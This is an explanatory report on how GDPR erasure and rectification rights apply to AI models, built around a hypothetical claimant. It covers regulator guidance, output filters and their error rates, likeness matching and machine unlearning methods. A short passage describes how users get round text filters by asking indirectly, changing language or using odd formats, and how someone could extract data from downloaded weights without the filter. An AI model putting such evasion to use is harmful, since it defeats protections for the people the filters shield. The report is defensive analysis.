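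Unlawful processing offers a shorter route to erasure, which may help with Hanna's voice. One example in the EDPB draft is an organisation that collects many public voice recordings to build and sell a voice generator. It can't rely on legitimate interest if it takes no additional measures to protect the recordings or limit misuse. If the audio app's maker collected regional radio broadcasts without such measures, and had no other legal basis, it would have trained on Hanna's broadcasts unlawfully, and she could demand erasure without any weighing of interests. She would still have to show that her broadcasts were in the collection.

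For the fraud statement, rectification is the natural choice. Article 18 may also help while the provider investigates, because a person who disputes the accuracy of data can demand that the controller restrict use of the data while it checks them. The article predates chatbots, but temporarily filtering the disputed statement seems a reasonable way to comply.

### CNIL's proportionality test

A provider may refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. National or EU law can exclude some rights, including for research and statistics where a right would seriously impede the work. Article 17 also has an exception for processing necessary for freedom of expression and information. A provider that refuses a request must explain why.

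None of these exceptions is about the cost of retraining, which may be the provider's main concern. CNIL considers cost as part of a more general balance between the claimant's rights and the company's freedom to conduct a business. It weighs how sensitive the data are and what could happen to the claimant if the model disclosed them. It also considers whether compliance is feasible for the company, how much computing, staff and money it would require, and what environmental impact it would have.

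CNIL gives an example for each outcome. In the first, a large language model was trained on many public sources and gives users proper information about the roles of certain public figures. One of these figures asks to be erased from the model. Retraining would be very expensive, so the provider may in principle refuse.

In the second example, a developer has trained a model for insurance companies on real cases. It did not make the model anonymous, because that would have reduced the model's performance. A person who had not objected to the use of their case finds that the model answers certain questions by revealing the financial settlement of their claim. Here the provider must in principle propose solutions.

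The public figure wants to be removed from a model that gives useful information about public life, while the insurance claimant wants to keep a payment private. The insurance developer also chose to accept a privacy risk for better performance, so it would be odd if it could then use the difficulty of removing data as an excuse. But CNIL doesn't say that the developer must retrain the model. "Solutions" could include a filter, which CNIL recommends when retraining is disproportionate, provided the company shows that the filter is effective and hard to circumvent.

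| Case | The person's interest | The provider's burden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public figure (CNIL) | Weak, as the information concerns public functions | Very expensive retraining | May in principle refuse |
| Insurance claimant (CNIL) | Strong, as the model reveals a private settlement | Depends on the solution | Must in principle propose solutions |
| Hanna's false conviction | Strong, as patients may believe it | Small for a filter, very large for retraining | Should stop the statement but need not retrain |
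| Hanna's home town | Usually weak, but strong if she is in danger | Small for a filter, very large for retraining | Depends on her reasons |

CNIL doesn't discuss a case exactly like Hanna's, so the last two rows apply its test. A false conviction is close to CNIL's example of a harmful hallucination. The public has no interest in reading it, and the provider can't argue that it serves freedom of information. The public figure's case is therefore a poor precedent for refusing Hanna. Even a politician would have a good claim if the chatbot invented a conviction, because the statement wouldn't properly inform anyone.

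The provider's best argument is that it can't guarantee a filter will work, because the filter may miss some wordings and may block accurate answers about Hanna's clinic. Those risks affect how the provider should build the filter, but they don't justify leaving the accusation in place.

CNIL's guidance is one national authority's reading of the law. Many of the largest AI companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, where a different authority takes the lead and may not give cost the same weight. CNIL also warns that if methods for finding and removing data improve, companies may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

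### Can a claimant demand full retraining?

Juliussen and colleagues, whom Grasshoff and colleagues quote, read Article 17 much more strictly. They argue that full retraining is the only current method proven to guarantee that the data are gone, so a claimant with a right to erasure has a legal basis for demanding it and the provider should comply.

The wording of the GDPR gives some support to the view that cost does not excuse a controller from erasing its own data. When a person wants data erased, a controller that has made the data public need only take reasonable steps to tell other organisations, with regard to available technology and cost, and Article 19 has an exception for disproportionate effort. The legislators could have included a similar exception in the duty to erase the controller's own data, but they set no such limit there.

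Under the GDPR's introductory recitals, however, the right to data protection must be balanced against other fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business. The factual premise is also too strong, since some exact unlearning methods also come with guarantees, but only under certain conditions. It would be hard to defend a rule that required a provider to repeat months of training the next day over one person's home town.

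This disagreement mostly disappears if the provider is going to train a new model anyway. CNIL suggests that companies retrain periodically, handle many requests together, and use filters in the meantime. Leaving Hanna's staff page out of the next training run costs very little compared with the run itself. A provider may have a good case for refusing to retrain immediately, but it would need a better reason than cost to knowingly use the page again next year.

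The strict reading would help Hanna less with the conviction, because the training data contain no document about it for the provider to leave out.

### Are rights over training data misplaced?

Lokke Moerel, a law professor at Tilburg University who also works for the law firm Morrison & Foerster, takes almost the opposite view from Juliussen. In an opinion article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, she argues that claimants gain little from rights over training data and should direct their requests at outputs.

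She first argues that regulators make contradictory demands, telling developers to remove as much personal data as possible before training but also to find individuals in what remains. Records that make people traceable would undo some of the anonymisation. Second, deleting a page from the training data has no effect on existing models and may not change the next model's answers. Third, lists on which people can opt out of web collection leave the work to individuals. Most people will never sign up, and companies may treat their silence as permission.

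Moerel argues that developers should remove or disguise private people's data before training and block any that still appears in answers. Information about public figures could stay in the training data, because a chatbot trained without it couldn't identify the king of the Netherlands. Public figures could still complain about particular outputs.

For the false conviction, Moerel's approach gives the same result as CNIL's, probably faster than searching the training data would. It works less well for the home town, because if the provider filters only outputs, the town stays in the weights, and anyone with a copy of the model can try to extract it without the filter. Her point that deletion may not change the next model holds when other pages repeat the fact, but it is much weaker when the staff page is the only source.

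She also concedes that developers of image and video models are more likely to be able to compare a file from a claimant with their training data. The same should be true of sound recordings, so rights over training data may be more useful to Hanna for her broadcasts than for text about her.

### Filters now, unlearning later

The draft guidelines of July 2026 come closest to a European timetable for removing data that a model has disclosed. The passage concerns only special categories of data, such as health, political opinions and sexual orientation. Article 9 protects these most strictly, and companies generally may not process them without a specific exception.

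A developer that collects billions of web pages will pick up some of these data even if it tries not to. The EDPB draws on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about search engines. The court held that the ban applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", so it takes effect when the search engine checks a result that somebody has asked it to remove. The EDPB thinks similar reasoning can apply to AI developers, case by case, if they collected the data only incidentally and took precautions.

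The company must continue those precautions after the product is on the market by monitoring what the system produces. If special category data appear, it should immediately prevent them from appearing again, for example by strengthening an output filter or restricting certain prompts. In the longer term, it should also consider unlearning or another process with equal effect. The EDPB adds that unlearning may become an alternative to filters or retraining if it can one day guarantee the deletion of specific data. It also wants companies to delete data from their training sets when a claimant plausibly indicates that the data belong to a special category.

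If the chatbot had said Hanna had a serious illness, this passage would cover the answer. A fraud conviction falls under Article 10, which has separate rules on criminal records, and the EDPB's list of measures doesn't mention it. A provider could sensibly follow the same sequence, since a false conviction can do as much harm as a disclosed illness, but Hanna could not cite the passage as a direct obligation.

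Lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs, writing on the firm's blog Privacy World, doubt the comparison with search engines because a search engine can remove a result for one person and verify that it is gone, while a model's developer can only hide data that remain in the weights. They conclude that filters don't reduce the interference with people's rights and that the EDPB would in practice reward companies for documenting their efforts.

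They are right about the weights, but most of the harm to Hanna would come from patients who read the answer, and a working filter reduces that harm. The criticism is stronger for models that anyone can download, because the people who run them can leave out the filter. The EDPB published the guidelines for consultation, so the final wording may differ.

### How quickly must the provider act?

The provider must respond without undue delay and within one month. It can take two more months if the request is complex or the provider has received many requests, but it must tell the claimant about the extension and the reasons for it within the first month. If Hanna files on 3 March, she should have a decision or a notice of extension by 3 April, and a decision by 3 June at the latest. If the provider refuses the request, it must tell her within the first month, give its reasons and explain how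 she can challenge the refusal.

CNIL says the amount of retraining needed can justify an extension. Three months will still often be too short, since Moerel estimates that retraining a sophisticated language model takes several months. CNIL therefore suggests using a filter until the next training run. It also recommends that the provider tell the claimant whether it has applied the request to the training data, the model or both. Otherwise, if the provider had deleted only the staff page, Hanna might read "we have deleted your data", see her home town in the next answer and conclude that the provider had lied.

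### Changes to the GDPR under the Digital Omnibus

EU legislators are negotiating changes that could affect several of these steps. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. One amendment would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not necessarily be personal for one company just because another company could identify the person. A provider could have used this to argue that its weights contain no personal data as far as it is concerned.

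The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, strongly urged legislators to reject the new definition. They argued in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* announcement of February 2026 that it went beyond the Court of Justice's case law. The member states' governments settled their negotiating position in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position keeps the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026).

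The rules on objections may matter more for Hanna. The Commission wanted the GDPR to state that companies can rely on legitimate interest for AI. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025) explains that, in return, companies would have to give people an unconditional right to object. Hanna would no longer have to describe her situation, and the provider could not reject her objection by arguing that its own grounds were more compelling.

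The governments' version also supports legitimate interest as a basis for AI training but seems to drop this advantage for claimants. noyb's *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" for AI companies* (2026) points out that this version merely refers to the existing right in Article 21, which would apply anyway. The reference therefore adds no protection. noyb is campaigning against the proposal, however, and its broader claim that companies could use personal data for AI with almost no limits is hard to reconcile with the fact that this right would remain.

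Another proposal would let AI developers process leftover special category data under certain conditions. They would have to avoid and remove such data where possible and otherwise prevent its disclosure, according to Linklaters' *The EU Digital Omnibuses AI and the Amish*. This resembles the EDPB's draft guidelines and would give filters stronger legal support. The Commission also wants to protect companies from abusive access requests. The EDPB supports clearer rules on abuse but objects to treating a request as abusive because the person has a purpose other than data protection. If that rule became law, a provider might refuse Hanna a copy of her data because she wanted it for a defamation case.

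None of these changes apply yet. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the European Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027 and can start negotiating a final text with the governments only after that. A provider that receives Hanna's request before the changes take effect must decide it under the current GDPR.

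## How well do output filters work, and what do they cost?

Even if the provider of Hanna's chatbot leaves her staff page out of its next training run, it needs an output filter in the meantime. A stricter filter usually misses less but wrongly blocks more, and how bad each problem gets depends on the kind of filter.

### Where each filter acts

A system can check the user's prompt or upload before the model runs, or check the output before the user sees it. Video platforms also check material that people made elsewhere.

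| Filter | What it checks | Most useful for | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact name block | Text, for a listed name | Urgent complaints about a rare name | Blocks everyone who has the name |
| Personal-data detector | Text, for names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details | People who have never complained | Misses details that lack a clear context |
| Context classifier | The question and answer together | A false statement about one person | Misjudges ambiguous answers |
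| Prompt refusal | The prompt, for a request about a named person | Pictures or voices that users request by name | Misses people whom nobody named |
| Consent check | A recording from the person who wants to clone a voice | Uploads of someone else's voice | Does nothing about stock voices |
| Likeness matching | Images, video or audio, against enrolled people | Fakes of people who have enrolled | Confuses strangers with enrolled people |

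A context classifier is often a second language model. The provider could tell it to check whether an answer accuses Hanna, the physiotherapist and former newsreader, of a crime. The classifier could then let through an accurate answer about her clinic or about a namesake's real conviction, both of which a name block would stop.

Refusing a prompt takes little compute because the system rejects the request before it generates anything. An image generator might refuse to draw a named politician. But a refusal wouldn't help Hanna with the audio app, because its users ask it to read an article aloud and never mention her.

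### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, and people on social media soon found more names.

According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), a hard-coded filter was stopping the model's output before it reached the user. In a test that 404 Media describes, the chat also broke off when a user typed Mayer's name backwards and asked ChatGPT to reverse it. The prompt did not contain the name in its normal form, so the filter was probably reading the answer.

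The oldest known block concerns Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica first saw ChatGPT fail on his name a few months later.

| Name | Known complaint |
|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Threatened a defamation suit over the invented prison sentence |
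| Jonathan Turley | Wrote publicly that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him; did not sue |
| Guido Scorza | Described on X how he had used the GDPR to request deletion of his data |
| Jonathan Zittrain | None known |
| David Faber | None known |
| David Mayer | None known; OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake |

OpenAI has not explained the other blocks. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* calls Ars Technica's account of the reasons largely speculation. The explanation is convincing for Hood because of the settlement, and at least plausible for Scorza. But a complaint did not always lead to a block. Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, and ChatGPT could still write his name. Turley, whose name ChatGPT blocked, said OpenAI had never contacted him.

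ChatGPT's filter matched only the text of a name, so it couldn't distinguish between people called David Mayer. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who asks ChatGPT to sort a class list and gets an error because a pupil is named David Mayer. Outsiders could also exploit the filter by putting a blocked name on a web page, which might prevent ChatGPT from processing the page.

The blocks affected only OpenAI's consumer apps, not its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models (Willison, 2024, *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*). This was because OpenAI had put the filter in ChatGPT and not in the API. A deployer's chatbot could therefore have gone on repeating the claim about Hood. This is why CNIL wants providers to give deployers the means to apply such filters themselves.

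OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer" in early December 2024, but the other five names still produced errors. On 25 April 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), an advocacy group, reported that ChatGPT still would not answer "Who is Jonathan Turley?" That test is more than a year and a half old and OpenAI has released many new models since, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT would answer today. An OpenAI spokesman told The New York Times (report in the AI Incident Database) that the company does not comment on individual cases, but that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. OpenAI's current removal process covers particular information about a person, so a successful request should not require removing that person from ChatGPT's answers entirely.

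Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, complained that the company had first defamed and then deleted him, and that people in his position have little recourse. Hanna would have the same problem if the chatbot could no longer write her name. Patients using it would not read about the conviction, but they would not find her clinic either. OpenAI said this all-or-nothing effect was why it did not block a public figure's wrong birth date. A context classifier can be more selective, but it sometimes makes mistakes.

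### General rules or a block list?

CNIL prefers general rules to a list of people who have exercised their rights. Where a product isn't supposed to output personal data, the rules should detect such data and replace them with pseudonyms. Providers can do this with named entity recognition, which is software that labels the names, places and dates in a text. Such a rule also protects people who don't know that the model has memorised their phone number.

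A block list can also reveal who objected. CNIL is concerned that the filter changes the statistical pattern of the outputs, which may make it easier to identify the people on the list. ChatGPT users assembled a list of blocked names within days without statistical analysis and guessed at the reasons. Some decided that David Mayer, one of the names, must be an heir to the Rothschild banking fortune. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported users' warnings about the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide information draws attention to it.

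Encrypting the list would not have kept the names secret, because outsiders only had to enter names and watch for the error message. A filter that removes one false sentence from an otherwise ordinary answer is much harder to notice.

General rules can't stop the false claim about Hanna, however. If a patient asks who she is and a detector masks the name in the answer, the patient still reads that "[private person]" has a conviction for fraud and knows who that is. The detector may hide Hanna's phone number, but to block the false claim, the provider needs a filter that contains information about her case.

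CNIL says that where general rules aren't an option, providers should consider a block list, keep it secure and assess its effect on the outputs. Security matters a great deal for a list of false accusations, because a leak would spread the claims that people had asked the company to suppress.

The provider could combine a list with a context classifier. The system would first search each answer for listed names, which takes very little computing, and send only the answers that contain one to the classifier. If the list has 10,000 people and each name appears in one answer in a million, the classifier would have to check at most 1% of all answers. Answers about someone who merely shares a listed name would usually go through after a short delay.

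### How much does a personal-data detector miss?

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that finds personal data in text. OpenAI recommends it mainly for cleaning documents, logs and training data, and uses a tuned version in its own privacy work. The company doesn't say that ChatGPT's answers go through the filter, but a deployer could use it on a chatbot's output, and the model card (OpenAI, 2026) contains unusually detailed error rates.

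Privacy Filter started as a small language model that predicted the next token. OpenAI then converted it to label every token in a text at once, using the words on both sides. It looks for eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. It has no category for criminal convictions. For each token, the model estimates the probability that it begins, continues or ends one of these items, is a whole item by itself, or is ordinary text. A second step chooses the most plausible sequence of labels, so that the filter masks a whole phone number instead of a few digits.

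On PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic benchmark, Privacy Filter found 98% of the personal data (its recall), and 94% of what it flagged was personal data (its precision). Precision rose to 97% after OpenAI corrected for missing labels in the benchmark.

The model did much worse when OpenAI tested how heavily it relies on clues. OpenAI generated about 3,500 short English examples. Some put a clue before the personal detail ("This is my home landline number"), some put it after, and some gave only the detail.

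| Recall | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Name | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| Phone number | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Date | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Address | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| All eight categories | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |

An email address is easy to recognise by its format, while a street address can look like any other place. A chatbot answering a question about someone will usually give a clue first, such as "Her address is", so the first column is the most relevant. Even in that column, the filter missed more than half of the street addresses. These examples are artificial, and longer answers may give the filter more context, but a provider shouldn't assume that the filter will catch 98% of the personal data in its own product.

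The filter's accuracy also depended on the subject matter. On a set of synthetic medical consultations and legal questions, recall was 79.5% and precision only 41.4%. Precision was low partly because the data set counts only details about the person asking the question, so masking anyone else's details counted as an error. When OpenAI trained the filter further on a tenth of the set's training examples, both figures rose to about 96%. A deployer could probably improve the filter similarly by training it on some labelled examples from its own product.

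The filter's recall also varies by language. On the main benchmark, it was 96.5% in German and 93.7% in Dutch. In a separate synthetic test of other languages, it ranged from 93.1% in Portuguese to 80.1% in Hausa. OpenAI warns that the filter may miss uncommon names and names that follow regional conventions, so it may give less protection to people whose names were rare in its training data.

### Delay and running cost

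In the model card's example, Privacy Filter took 65 milliseconds to process a seven-word sentence. This was a single run, not a benchmark, and OpenAI doesn't specify the hardware, but a delay that short would hardly bother a chatbot user.

The filter can run on a laptop. It needs little computing because it uses only 50 million of its 1.5 billion weights for each token. A chatbot that used 50 billion weights per token would need about a thousand times as much, since computing per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights used. Anyone can download the filter, and Amazon's cloud business has offered it since July, according to AWS's *OpenAI privacy-filter for PII detection and masking is now available* (2026). Deployers pay for the hardware it runs on.

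Delay is more noticeable when a chatbot displays its answer as it writes. Each layer of Privacy Filter uses up to 128 tokens on either side of a word. If the chatbot writes 50 tokens a second and the system holds back 128 of them, the text appears about two and a half seconds late. Holding back fewer tokens would shorten the delay, but the filter would have less of the text that follows a detail. For phone numbers, that text raised recall from 32% to 57%. If the system instead displays text immediately and deletes private details a moment later, the user may already have read them.

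A second large model that checks context costs more, but not much more if it reads only 1% of answers. Staff time is probably the larger expense for that design, because someone has to write an accurate entry for each successful claimant, handle complaints from people who share their name, and retest the filter after every major update.

### Matching against 100,000 people

An image generator's provider could let people enrol their faces, turn each face into an embedding, and compare every new picture with all the embeddings. But each person added to the list makes a false match more likely.

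Suppose the false match rate for a single comparison is *f*, and *N* people have enrolled. If errors are independent, the chance that an innocent picture matches at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ

If a filter compares each picture with photos of 100,000 people, and each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, the chance that a picture of none of them triggers a match is 1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Only very good face recognition software achieves an error rate that low.

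| People enrolled | Innocent outputs that match, at 1 in a million | At 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 9.5% |

If the generator makes a million pictures of faces a day, and 100 of them show an enrolled person, the filter will flag about 95,000 other pictures along with those 100. Only about one match in a thousand will be correct. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each match, the provider needs about 100 reviewers working eight-hour days. If the provider blocks every match automatically instead, it will wrongly deny users about 95,000 pictures a day to stop 100.

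Errors are not fully independent. A face that resembles one enrolled person may also resemble that person's brother, and a very ordinary face may match dozens of people. The average number of false matches per picture would still be 0.1, but they would be concentrated in fewer pictures, so fewer than 9.5% of pictures would have a match. The burden would fall repeatedly on the same users, and more heavily on demographic groups that the software confuses more often. At ten times the false match rate, 63% of innocent pictures would match somebody.

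For voices, the list has to be much shorter. At a false match rate of 0.1% per comparison, a list of 500 voices would wrongly flag 39% of innocent recordings. Raising the threshold would reduce these errors but let more synthetic copies through.

Combining different signals works better. If a voice check rejects 99% of the videos that match an enrolled face by accident, the 9.5% in the example falls to about 0.1%. But a system that requires both matches will miss a video that pairs the person's face with someone else's voice.

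### YouTube's likeness detection

YouTube runs the best-documented system of this kind. It checks uploaded videos, so it finds fakes from any generator, but only after someone has made them. According to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026), the tool has been open to all adult creators since May 2026, although it is still experimental and unavailable in some countries.

To enrol, a channel's owner or manager submits a government-issued ID and a short selfie video. YouTube makes a template of the face and compares it once with each new upload. It does not scan older videos. The person can then review the matches and ask YouTube to remove a video, but YouTube may refuse, for example if the video is a parody.

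YouTube says on its help page that the tool may miss AI-generated videos and may flag real footage of the person, such as clips from their own channel. The page gives no rates for either error.

The closest thing to a measurement is the number of removals, which YouTube called "very small", according to eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities*. According to a Verge report copied in techyes' *Youtube is expanding its ai deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*, YouTube vice president Amjad Hanif said that people may see many matches but request very few removals because most of the videos are fairly harmless. We can't infer the false match rate from the low number of requests, since a correct match can be a harmless joke. But the low number suggests that automatically blocking every match would remove a lot of material that the enrolled people don't mind.

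Since August 2026, enrolled people have had the stronger option of turning a match into a likeness claim, which can block the video completely. PPC Land (2026) notes that these claims offer no way to share the video's revenue instead. Rijo explains that the uploader can dispute a claim on four grounds: the person consented; the video is parody, satire or in the public interest; nobody altered or made it with AI; or the claimed content doesn't appear in it. The last ground helps uploaders who happen to look like an enrolled person, but they have to dispute the claim themselves to get the video back.

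YouTube also added voice matching to its likeness detection in September to make matches more accurate, according to Macdonald (2026) in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*. Diab (2026) announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* that on 4 December YouTube began introducing a tool that looks for AI imitations of participating artists' singing voices. The second tool won't help Hanna because she doesn't sing.

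The system reduces privacy even for people who never enrol, because it has to scan every face in a new video, including children's, to find the enrolled ones. YouTube says it cannot identify people who haven't enrolled and immediately discards their data. It keeps an enrolled person's name, selfie video and template for up to three years after they last signed in, unless they withdraw earlier.

People who want protection on several services have to enrol in each one. A shared register could spare them this. In June 2026, the actress Cate Blanchett and Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament, launched RSL Media's free Human Consent Registry, where anyone can set rules for the use of their identity in AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool*). Hanna could state her wishes there once, but they would protect her only if AI companies consulted the register.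 If companies compared every output with a register of millions of faces or voices, false matches would be a far bigger problem than with their own shorter lists.

### Consent checks before voice cloning

A voice-cloning service can avoid most of this problem by asking users to prove that the voice is theirs. The user makes a new recording, and the service compares it with the sample they want to clone. Each check needs only one comparison, however many people use the service. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the check would reject about 999 of every 1,000 users who upload a stranger's voice and then record their own. A user who already has a synthetic copy of the stranger's voice is harder to stop.

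ElevenLabs, a large voice-generation company, uses such a check for its professional voice clones. The user has to submit a recording to pass, according to the company's technical documentation, *Verify PVC verification captcha*. In March 2025, Biometric Update reported on a study which found that some other services only required users to tick a box saying that the person had given permission, which a dishonest user can do as easily as an honest one.

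ElevenLabs also has a block list, No-Go Voices, which covered hundreds of public figures at the time of that report. In its safety policy, the company still says it blocks the cloning of "celebrity and other high risk voices", according to the version ConductAtlas (2026) captured on 30 September. ElevenLabs can keep the list short because few people are famous enough to be on it. Hanna, a former newsreader on regional radio, almost certainly isn't, so a consent check would offer better protection.

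Neither measure would help if the narrator in the audio app is a stock voice, because no user uploaded anything and the actress consented to the use of her own voice. The app's maker could compare its few stock voices with Hanna's recordings, but it would still have to decide how much resemblance is too much.

### Can users get round the filter?

Users can often get round a text filter by asking indirectly, changing the language or requesting an unusual format. In OpenAI's tests, Privacy Filter's recall ranged from 63% to 98% across difficult text formats. CNIL describes a robust filter as one that people cannot circumvent. Read literally, that description would exclude almost all filters for free text.

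A provider can still measure how well its filter handles ordinary questions. Suppose the conviction appears in 3% of the chatbot's answers about Hanna. The provider could run the filter on 300 such answers in different wordings. If the filter catches them all, its miss rate for answers like these is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Fewer than about 3 in 10,000 people who ask about her would then see the accusation, compared with 300 before. To measure false positives, the provider should also run the filter on accurate answers about her clinic and her namesakes.

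That would probably be enough for the false conviction, because someone who has to work hard to make a chatbot call Hanna a fraudster has little reason to believe it.

If she were hiding from a violent former partner, filtering out her home town would not be enough. He would have a strong reason to keep trying to get past the filter, and he would need to succeed only once. He could also look for a copy of the model without the filter. To protect her, the provider would have to remove the town from the model's weights.

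## Can a person be removed from a trained model without retraining it?

If the provider doesn't want to repeat months of training to remove Hanna's home town from the model's weights, it can try machine unlearning. It trains the finished model a little further, or edits some of its weights, to undo what the model learned from her staff page. This can make the model less likely to name the town, but showing that the information is gone from the weights is much harder.

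### The goal of unlearning

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, define the goal by comparison with a retrained model. They divide the training data into a forget set, which here would be the staff page and its copies, and a retain set, which is everything else. The unlearned model should behave like a model trained from the start on the retain set alone:

π_unlearned(*y* | *x*) ≈ π_retrained(*y* | *x*)

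Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a model gives the answer *y* to the prompt *x*.

By this definition, a successfully unlearned model may still name Hanna's town. A model trained without the staff page could guess the town from her surname, and the unlearned model should guess it about as often. Unlearning is even less suited to the invented fraud conviction, because there is no document to put in the forget set. A retrained model would probably make up the conviction just as often.

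Removing data is also different from suppressing an output. Grasshoff and colleagues don't count filters as unlearning, because the data stay in the model. A model that has learned to reply "I don't know" to questions about Hanna may still contain the town. Ordinary users wouldn't notice the difference, but it matters when someone downloads the weights or trains the model further, because the remaining information can come out again.

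Developers don't have the retrained model, so they approach it indirectly. Pang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF-OPD*, write the usual objective as a sum of two penalties:

minimise *L*_forget + λ × *L*_retain

The first penalty is large while the model still reproduces the forget set. The second, weighted by λ, grows as the model gets worse at everything else.

### Gradient ascent

Training moved the weights to make the staff page's sentence about Hanna's town more probable. Gradient ascent moves them the opposite way. It minimises

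*L*_GA = average of log π(*y* | *x*) over the forget set

This quantity has no lowest value. As the probability of the sentence approaches zero, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so the method never finishes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues show that the method can keep changing the weights about as strongly after the model has stopped producing the sentence as it did before. In their tests, the model soon became useless for other tasks and wrote gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse.

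The standard protection is to add ordinary training on the retain set, so that each update that moves the model away from Hanna's page also trains it to keep its other knowledge. This helps, but the forgetting and retention terms conflict, and the forgetting term can still outweigh the other if training continues long enough.

### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang, Lin and colleagues proposed a loss that weakens the push as the model forgets. It borrows from preference training, in which a model sees a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) uses only the worse answer, which is the text to be forgotten:

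*L*_NPO = (2/β) × average of log(1 + *r*^β), where *r* = π_now(*y* | *x*) / π_original(*y* | *x*)

The ratio *r* starts at 1 and falls as the sentence becomes less probable. Differentiating the loss gives a gradient ascent step multiplied by 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β), which is 1 at the start. When the sentence is a hundredth as probable as it was at the start, this factor is about 0.02 if β is 1, so the method has almost stopped, but it is still 0.77 if β is 0.1. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

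The researchers tested NPO on TOFU, a 2024 benchmark of 200 invented authors. Each has a biography and 20 questions with answers (*FAME*, 2025). Researchers train a model on all the authors and then try to remove some of them. Because the authors are invented, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. The data set is also small enough to train a comparison model without the forgotten authors. Earlier methods struggled to forget 10% of the authors, while NPO with a retain term gave reasonable results even at 50%.

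TOFU found that none of the methods it tested could completely remove its fictional authors without making the model worse. MUSE, another benchmark from 2024, tests the removal of much longer texts against six criteria. *FAME* reports that most methods only partly reduced memorisation on MUSE and significantly damaged the model's performance on the data it was supposed to keep.

### Editing stored facts

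Direct editing treats a layer of the model as the key-value store described earlier. Inside the layer, a vector *k* represents the name "Hanna", and a matrix *W* turns it into a vector *v* that carries facts about her, so *Wk* = *v*. ROME, a method from 2022, changes one fact in four steps:

1. It finds a layer that strongly affects the answer about the home town.
2. It computes *k* from several sentences that contain the name.
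3. It searches for a new vector *v*\* that makes the model give a different answer, such as "unknown".
4. It changes *W* so that *Wk* = *v*\*, while disturbing the results for other keys as little as possible.

MEMIT spreads its weight changes over several layers so that it can edit many facts at once. AlphaEdit restricts its weight changes to directions that should not affect other stored knowledge.

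Editing seems well suited to correcting a single fact. Removing a person is a much bigger job, because the model may connect Hanna with the town through her name, her clinic or her old radio station. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) compared several methods on RWKU, a benchmark of 200 famous people whom models learned about in their original training. The perplexity in the table measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so a large rise means its language has deteriorated.

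| Method, on Llama-3.2 | Recall of facts about the celebrities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 39.7 | 12.9 |
| ROME | 38.7 | 12.9 |
| MEMIT | 38.0 | 12.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 37.2 | 12.8 |
| NPO, three layers | 39.1 | 12.9 |
| NPO, all weights | 35.9 | 13.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.6 | 976 |

The editing methods left the model intact but removed almost none of what it had learned about the celebrities. Gradient ascent removed that information but wrecked the model. The paper tests unlearning from only a few examples, which is hard for all these methods, and NPO might do better with more text. A provider that knows of only one staff page would also have few examples to work with.

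### Teaching the model to refuse

The best recent result on RWKU comes from a different approach, in which Pang and colleagues train one copy of a model (the student) to match another (the teacher). When a question is about the person to be removed, the teacher gets an extra instruction saying that the question concerns a private person and that the correct behaviour is to refuse politely. The student answers without this instruction, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's at every token of that answer. For questions about other subjects, the teacher has no extra instruction either, so the student learns to go on answering them as before.

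The researchers found a weakness in this scheme. A teacher may assign a very low probability to the first word of a revealing answer but not to the rest. Once the answer has begun "Hanna comes from", even a model instructed to refuse tends to complete the sentence. They therefore measured how much the instruction lowers the log-probability of each token in a revealing answer, and gave weak teachers extra training until the average drop was above 1, both overall and in the second half of the answer. A drop of 1 makes a token about 37% as probable as before.

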